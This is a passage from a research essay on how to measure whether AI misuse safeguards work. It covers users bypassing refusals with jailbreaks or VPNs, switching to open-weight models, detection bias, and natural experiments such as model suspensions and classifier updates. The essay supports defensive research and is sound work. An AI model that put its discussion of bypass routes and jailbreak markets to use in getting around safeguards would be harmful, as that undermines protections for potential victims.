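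Misusers may also learn to hide better. Recorded misuse of the guarded model then falls and misuse of the alternatives stays flat, just as if people had given up, but the number of victims doesn't change. So at least one measure of total incidents has to come from a source that doesn't depend on providers detecting misuse.

Several rows of the table will apply at once, each to different people. A safeguard might make teenagers give up on making fake nude pictures while professional fraudsters switch to another model. Researchers should therefore fill in the table separately for each kind of misuse.

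### The exposure design with kinds of misuse in place of states

The studies of heroin deaths compared states that had relied on OxyContin to different degrees. A similar study of AI misuse could compare kinds of misuse, countries or criminal groups that had relied on a model to different degrees before its safeguard changed.

Let e be the share of the harm from one kind of misuse that involved the guarded model beforehand. If the new safeguard blocks all of these users, it multiplies their part of the harm by R and leaves the rest alone. The total for that kind of misuse then changes by

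e·R + (1 − e) − 1 = (R − 1)·e

plus the effect of everything else that is going on. If those other causes change all kinds of misuse by the same percentage of the original total, they cancel out of the comparison, and the slope of the change against e is R − 1.

For example, suppose the guarded model played a part in 50 percent of the losses from fake invoices and 10 percent of those from romance scams. After the update, losses from fake invoices fall by 2.5 percent and losses from romance scams rise by 7.5 percent. Dividing the difference in changes (−10 percentage points) by the difference in exposures (40 points) gives an R − 1 of −0.25, so R is 0.75. The safeguard removed a quarter of the harm that had depended on the model. The totals alone would not reveal this reduction, because other causes added 10 percent to both kinds of loss.

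The design fails if reliance on the model was low everywhere. When e ranges only from 0 to 5 percent, even a perfect safeguard lowers the total by at most 5 percent, and ordinary variation in crime would easily hide a drop that small. This may well have been true of the beginners on cybercrime forums, who mostly used ready-made scripts.

Each unit of comparison has its own difficulty. Kinds of misuse differ widely in how much they rely on AI, but there are only a dozen or so, and ransomware and fake nude pictures have little reason to follow the same trend. There are more countries, but VPNs hide where attackers are, and their victims often live in another country. Countries work better for local offenses, such as fake pictures of classmates. Criminal groups would give the most direct comparison, but investigators know the tools of only a few, mostly groups that were caught. Combining kinds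 of misuse with countries and months would help if the incident reports are detailed enough.

Researchers also have to measure e before the safeguard changes. The state comparisons were possible because the national drug survey had covered OxyContin by name since 2004. The FDA describes this as an exception, since the survey otherwise lacks questions about specific products. Adding questions about named AI models to a crime survey now would give later researchers the same kind of baseline.

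### The Fable 5 suspension as a natural experiment

A natural experiment is a change that researchers didn't arrange but can study as if they had. The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 looks like a good candidate at first, because the date is exact and nobody had time to prepare. The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and Anthropic abruptly cut off every customer.

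However, the model had been public for only three days. Hardly anyone could have come to rely on it, so e was close to zero for every kind of misuse. The suspension was also worldwide, which leaves no unaffected country for comparison. All other Anthropic models stayed available, so many customers could move to Opus 4.8 without opening a new account.

The end of the suspension is no easier to study. Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, so any change in misuse in July could have come from the model's return or from the classifier.

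The suspension is also a poor test of safeguards because it took the model away from everyone instead of blocking only some uses. Traffic records from those weeks could still show which models ordinary customers switched to, but misusers may have chosen differently.

### The release of Kimi K3's weights and updates to classifiers

Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, which gave attackers a new possible substitute for guarded models without changing the guarded models themselves. If guarded models had been holding attackers back, and Kimi K3 could replace those models, incidents should have risen after the release, mostly in the kinds of hacking that Kimi K3 handles well. Fraud that needs only convincing messages could serve as the comparison, because older models could already write such messages and the release should have had little effect on it.

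The release of Kimi K3's weights is a better test than the suspension, but other releases came close to it. Kimi K3 itself had come out 11 days earlier, and Z.ai planned to release the weights of the stronger GLM-5.3 at the end of August, so the period with Kimi K3's weights alone lasted about a month. Victims may take longer than that to discover a break-in. Few people can run so large a model themselves, and defenders got it on the same day as attackers. Finding no rise in break-ins that month would therefore be only weak evidence that blocked attackers had given up.

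Updates to safety classifiers are the most promising events to study, because a provider knows the exact hour of each one and which requests it affects. If an update covers only hacking, other misuse of the same model can serve as a comparison. Loosening a classifier is also informative. When Anthropic cut the fallbacks for biology questions in August, biologists who had gone to other models had a reason to come back, and the number who did would show how many had left. Most of them were legitimate users, so this would measure the burden on researchers better than it would measure misuse.

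The main difficulty is that providers often tighten a classifier just after a wave of abuse, which might have passed anyway. A provider could avoid this by updating randomly chosen accounts some weeks before the rest. Investigators would then follow both groups, on other platforms too if they could. Blocked users could blur the comparison by buying access to accounts that hadn't been updated yet. The trial would also leave a known weakness open to some users during those weeks, which may be acceptable for spam but not for help with biological weapons.

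### Italy's ChatGPT block in 2023

Two restrictions unrelated to misuse show how researchers can track people who reappear elsewhere. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared about 1,800 Italian users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with about 6,400 users in Austria and France.

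In the first two working days after the block, an Italian programmer's daily chance of releasing software fell by about half, from roughly 2.4 percent to 1.2 percent. The drop appeared only among programmers who listed an employer or other organization, and broader measures of their output did not change significantly. Over the next three working days, releases were back to normal.

Kreitmeir and Raschky then looked for evidence that people were getting around the block. They used data from other European Union countries to estimate what would have happened without it. On the first working day, Italy's score for Google searches about VPNs was 52.2 points higher than this estimate, and over the week it averaged 20.6 points higher. Use of Tor bridges, which are hard-to-block entrances to an anonymous network, rose by about 9.4 percent, while ordinary Tor connections barely changed.

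Google scales its search figures to a peak, so 52.2 points is not the share of Italians who looked for a VPN. The study did not observe programmers getting back into ChatGPT but inferred it from the timing, because searches surged just as output dipped and both soon returned to normal. Output would have recovered in the same way if programmers had moved to a different chatbot. The study gives some evidence about the formula's b, the share who bypass, but none about s, the share who switch.

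*Beyond Code* (2025) studied the same block and estimated that Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7 percent immediately afterwards. It points out that people who got around the block weaken this estimate, because they count as blocked but still had ChatGPT. If a share c of the affected users kept their access, the measured effect is 1 − c times the true one. If c were, hypothetically, 40 percent, a measured fall of 8.7 percent would mean a true fall of 14.5 percent among those who lost access.

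### Age checks on pornography websites

Since January 2023, half of the US states have passed laws that require pornography websites to check visitors' ages. Pornhub, the largest site, responded by blocking visitors from nearly all of these states. XVideos, a close competitor based in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws. People in these states therefore had one restricted product and a similar unrestricted one, as people do when one AI developer tightens its safeguards and its competitors don't.

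Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used Google search data to compare states that had such a law with an estimate, based on other states, of how searches would have developed without one. They published their hypotheses and method in advance. Over the three months after a law took effect, the changes were:

| Search term | Change |
|---|---|
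| Pornhub | −51% |
| XVideos | +48.1% |
| VPN | +23.6% |
| Porn | +4.3% |

The directions of the effects held when Lang and colleagues varied their analytical choices across 3,200 estimates. Searches for the two sites also correlated fairly closely with actual visits (0.84 for Pornhub and 0.81 for XVideos). The researchers concluded that people adapted mainly by moving to sites that did not check ages, although total consumption probably fell.

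The 51 percent and the 48.1 percent are relative to different starting amounts, which Google doesn't publish, so their similarity doesn't show that almost everyone switched. Google also assigns a search to a place by its internet connection, so someone in Texas who uses a VPN may be counted in another state or country and disappear from Texas's statistics.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided both problems with a panel of about 550,000 American internet users. The panelists had installed software that recorded the sites they visited and the time they spent there. Each device kept its registered location even when its owner used a VPN. For the 25 most-used adult sites, Brown and colleagues worked out what happened to every 100 hours that people had spent there before the restrictions:

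| What happened | Hours | Share of the 50 blocked hours |
|---|---|---|
| Remained on sites that never restricted access | 50 | Not blocked |
| Continued on restricted sites, probably through a VPN | 30 | 60% |
| Moved to unrestricted sites | 10 | 20% |
| Stopped | 10 | 20% |

In the formula, b is about 0.6 and s and g are about 0.2 each, measured in hours rather than people. Bypass accounted for three times as many hours as switching, whereas the search data had suggested that switching was the main response. Time on Pornhub fell by 54 percent, but time on all adult sites fell by only about 8 percent, so a study of Pornhub alone would have greatly overstated the laws' effect.

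The panel also misses private browsing and includes only adults, though the laws aim to protect minors. Brown and colleagues couldn't observe VPN use directly, so they attributed nearly all the remaining time on restricted sites to VPNs. They measured the effects for only two months after each restriction.

We can learn little about AI misuse from the shares themselves, because the motives and available substitutes are different. But researchers could apply the same method to AI, following individuals across all the products they might use, including the obscure ones. Brown and colleagues could see visits to more than 200,000 smaller adult sites and found no meaningful shift towards them. Few professional criminals would join such a panel. But if the software also recorded refusals, with the panelists' consent, researchers could see what ordinary users do in the hour after an AI model refuses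 a request.

### How missing the people who switch biases the answer

Suppose a safeguard blocks 1,000 people, each of whom did one unit of harm before. Afterwards, 300 give up, 200 find a bypass and 500 switch to a private open-weight model. Bypass and substitute both do the full harm, so R is 0.7. Investigators detect 80 percent of the harm done with the guarded model but only 20 percent of the harm done with private models:

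| | True harm | Detected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Before the safeguard | 1,000 | 800 |
| After it, through a bypass | 200 | 160 |
| After it, through a private model | 500 | 100 |
| Total after it | 700 | 260 |

Detected harm falls from 800 to 260, or by 67.5 percent, while true harm falls by 30 percent. More generally, if k is the detection rate for the substitute divided by the rate for the guarded model, the investigators will measure

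measured R = b·v + k·s·r

In the example, k is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the measured R is 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.325. The error can also reverse the conclusion. If the private model did 1.8 times the original harm, the true R would be 1.1 and the measured R 0.425, so a safeguard that had increased total harm would appear to have cut it by more than half.

Investigators who know k can correct for it, but a rough guess isn't enough. In the original example, they detect harm from switching equal to 0.125 on the scale of R. If k could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, the true harm from switching is between 0.25 and 1.25, and R is between 0.45 and 1.45. Detecting many more cases would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from k.

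### Data that would find people who reappear elsewhere

No single source covers all the places where a blocked person might go:

| Data | What they could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Account links across providers | Whether a banned or refused user turns up at another company | Miss private models and stolen accounts |
| Downloads of stripped models | Whether demand rises after a safeguard tightens | One download may serve many people or nobody |
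| Forum prices of jailbreaks and accounts | Whether a bypass has become harder to get | Prices also rise when more people want to buy |
| Victim reports | Total incidents, whatever tool the offender used | Victims seldom know whether AI played a part |
| Seized devices | Every tool that an offender tried, and in what order | Few cases, mostly of less careful offenders |

Linking accounts across companies would help most in measuring switching between commercial models. Providers already share occasional tips, and one from OpenAI led Anthropic to a Kenyan operation, but research would require routine sharing. Each company could use the same secret key to turn its banned users' phone numbers or payment details into codes. An independent body could then count how many codes appear at two companies, without needing names. But banned users are only a small part of the people a safeguard blocks,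 and including everyone who got a refusal would expose many innocent people to scrutiny. Careful criminals would also avoid being matched by using new phone numbers.

Prices are more useful when combined with sales numbers. If prices rise and sales fall, jailbreaks have probably become harder to supply. If both rise, more people want jailbreaks, perhaps because the safeguard is now blocking them. Without knowledge of the market, every combination of price and sales changes is ambiguous, so prices work best as a warning that something has changed.

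Investigators could estimate the missing value of k from seized devices. Suppose police examine the computers of 100 fraudsters caught through bank records, with no help from AI companies. Fifty had used a guarded model, and its provider had already flagged 30 of them. The other 50 had used private models, and investigators had earlier linked only 6 of them to AI misuse. The detection rates are 60 and 12 percent, and k is 0.2. This estimate is valid only if the police were equally likely to catch both groups. If people who run private models are also better at hiding their money, the police will catch fewer of them and the estimate of k will be too high.

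### Intermediate outcomes for rare catastrophes

All these methods rely on counting incidents, but there may be no mass-casualty attacks for decades, with or without a safeguard. Suppose a safeguard halves the yearly chance of such an attack from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The chance of ten years without an attack is then about 90 percent without the safeguard and 95 percent with it, so a decade without an attack is almost no evidence that the safeguard works. A study with the usual statistical standards would need about 4,700 years of data with the safeguard, and as many without, to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

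Researchers therefore have to measure earlier steps that are more common. A simple breakdown is

attacks per year = serious planners per year × share who obtain the missing skill × share of those who succeed

If 5 people a year plan an attack, 10 percent of them obtain the skill and 2 percent of those succeed, the expected number of attacks is 0.01 a year. If the safeguard cuts the share who obtain the skill to 5 percent, the expected number falls to 0.005. A trial with harmless stand-in tasks could detect the difference between 10 and 5 percent with a little over 400 people in each group.

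To allow for substitution, such a trial would have to let participants in the guarded group turn to any open-weight model, search engine or textbook after a refusal, as a real attacker could. If they could use only the guarded model, the trial would measure how much help the safeguard withholds, but not whether they could have got it elsewhere. Paying them for success would give them a reason to keep trying, though a weaker one than a committed attacker has. Researchers would also have to repeat the trial whenever a much better open-weight model came out.

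An intermediate outcome is only useful if it changes along with the risk of an attack. The number of blocked requests is a poor choice because it rises both when more people try something dangerous and when a classifier becomes more sensitive. Better choices include failed plots, attempts to buy restricted materials, and evidence of technical progress on seized devices. These would also reveal planners who had moved to private models. They could also show the benefit of delay, which the trial misses. If a planner needs an extra year to learn a skill, the police have another year to discover the plot.
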